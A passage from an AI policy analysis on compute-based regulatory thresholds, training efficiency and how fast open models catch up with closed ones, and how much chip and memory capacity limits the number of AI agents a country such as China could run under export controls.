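| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The EU's threshold covers GPT-4, which is obsolete, and misses Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. Only Grok 4 is above California's threshold, and Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. DeepSeek's two models show that training became more efficient within one company, since one scores four points higher than the other after almost the same amount of training.

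The threshold still works well for covering the companies that reach new abilities first, since all four closed models in the table are above 10^25 FLOP. A developer can also calculate a model's FLOP before training begins, and the European Commission can change the number or designate a model below it. But the EU rule misses the cheaper model that arrives a few months later, often with public weights.

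Other thresholds have problems too. A later version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, added a training cost of $100 million to the test, according to Hyperdimensional. This would automatically raise the compute threshold as chips got cheaper, which would spare small companies. But it would also exempt larger runs just as each operation became more useful. A threshold tied to the largest current run would be even worse at catching Kimi K2.5, which used about an eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. Testing what a model can do avoids these problems, but a regulator would have to do it before the developer published the weights.

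### Who gains from better efficiency

Large amounts of computing power may stay valuable even as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can do more with the hardware they already have, including the companies with the most of it.

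Suppose one developer can train a model with 10^26 FLOP and another with 10^24. If training becomes three times as efficient, the smaller developer can build what used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the larger one can build what would have taken 3 × 10^26. The smaller developer gains access to older abilities, but the larger one still has a hundred times as much compute and will probably reach new abilities first. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the largest developers to look for dangerous abilities and warn others, so that society has time to prepare before those abilities spread.

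Results from 2026 fit the predicted order. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's index in November with a score of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both are closed models from the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as being "in a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

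The lead is much shorter than efficiency alone would suggest, however. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. At a threefold gain a year, that should have taken:

log 11.4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.2 years

Matching GPT-5 took less than six months. Even if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is twice the true figure, the expected time would still be 1.6 years. Matching Grok 4 took less than seven months, when it should have taken four years.

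Part of the explanation may be that xAI used its chips inefficiently, or that Kimi K2.5 does better on benchmarks than in practice. But the arithmetic also depends on everyone becoming more efficient at the same rate, and followers have an advantage because they can learn which methods worked, skip the failed experiments, and train on answers from better models. They therefore spend less than leaders did on many of the same discoveries.

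Computing power doesn't guarantee a good model either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier, while Moonshot's model was 64 days behind. Amazon may have been aiming for a cheaper model, so this is only weak evidence against the performance effect. Still, it makes chip counts a less reliable way to predict who will be ahead.

In hacking, the closed models' lead gives defenders roughly half a year. A browser maker could do a lot in that time by using the closed models to find flaws and by delivering fixes sooner. Half a year is far too short to introduce the stronger chip mechanisms in the Chip Security Act.

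### Running many copies takes many chips

A criminal may need only one working exploit, but a company that wants to replace its programmers, or a state that wants to launch millions of cyberattacks at once, needs to run many copies of a model simultaneously. Running more copies requires more memory and chips, however many times the owner downloads the weights.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the world's hardware could support, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips companies can make. They convert these shipments into a number of chips and multiply it by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

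With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so this implies roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures are upper limits that assume the chips do nothing else, and delays in building data centres would reduce them.

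If China got a tenth of that hardware, which is roughly its recent share, it could run about 3 million to 17 million of the most capable agents. Chip controls would then have left China far behind the United States, but it would still have an enormous digital workforce. Using cheaper models would increase the number of agents at least elevenfold, though each would do less demanding work.

Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anyone who wants to run a copied model on a large scale therefore has to compete with paying customers for chips, and a cloud provider that refuses to host a copied model can probably rent the chips to someone else.

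Newer chips also matter more for running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The first figure is higher because it uses a measure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. These matter because an agent has to keep its model and a long history of its work in memory, and even a fast chip produces nothing while it waits for data.

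At that rate of growth, a country that had 10% of the world's capacity to run agents and could get no new chips would have about 2.2% a year later. China makes its own chips and still gets foreign ones, so its share would fall more slowly. But the share provided by old and smuggled chips shrinks quickly, even when their owner has an excellent model.

The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Part of that drop comes from smaller models that do the same work, and those also run on old chips. A group with one server can therefore run more copies of a model at an older level of performance each year, without buying another chip.

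BIS's limit on rentals counts only arithmetic, so it is poorly suited to this kind of growth. Epoch AI's two growth rates together imply that the average unit of arithmetic could support almost 1.8 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier. If that continues, Chinese companies will be able to run more agents each year within the same limit. BIS could correct for this by adding a limit on memory bandwidth, as it already has for chip sales to China.
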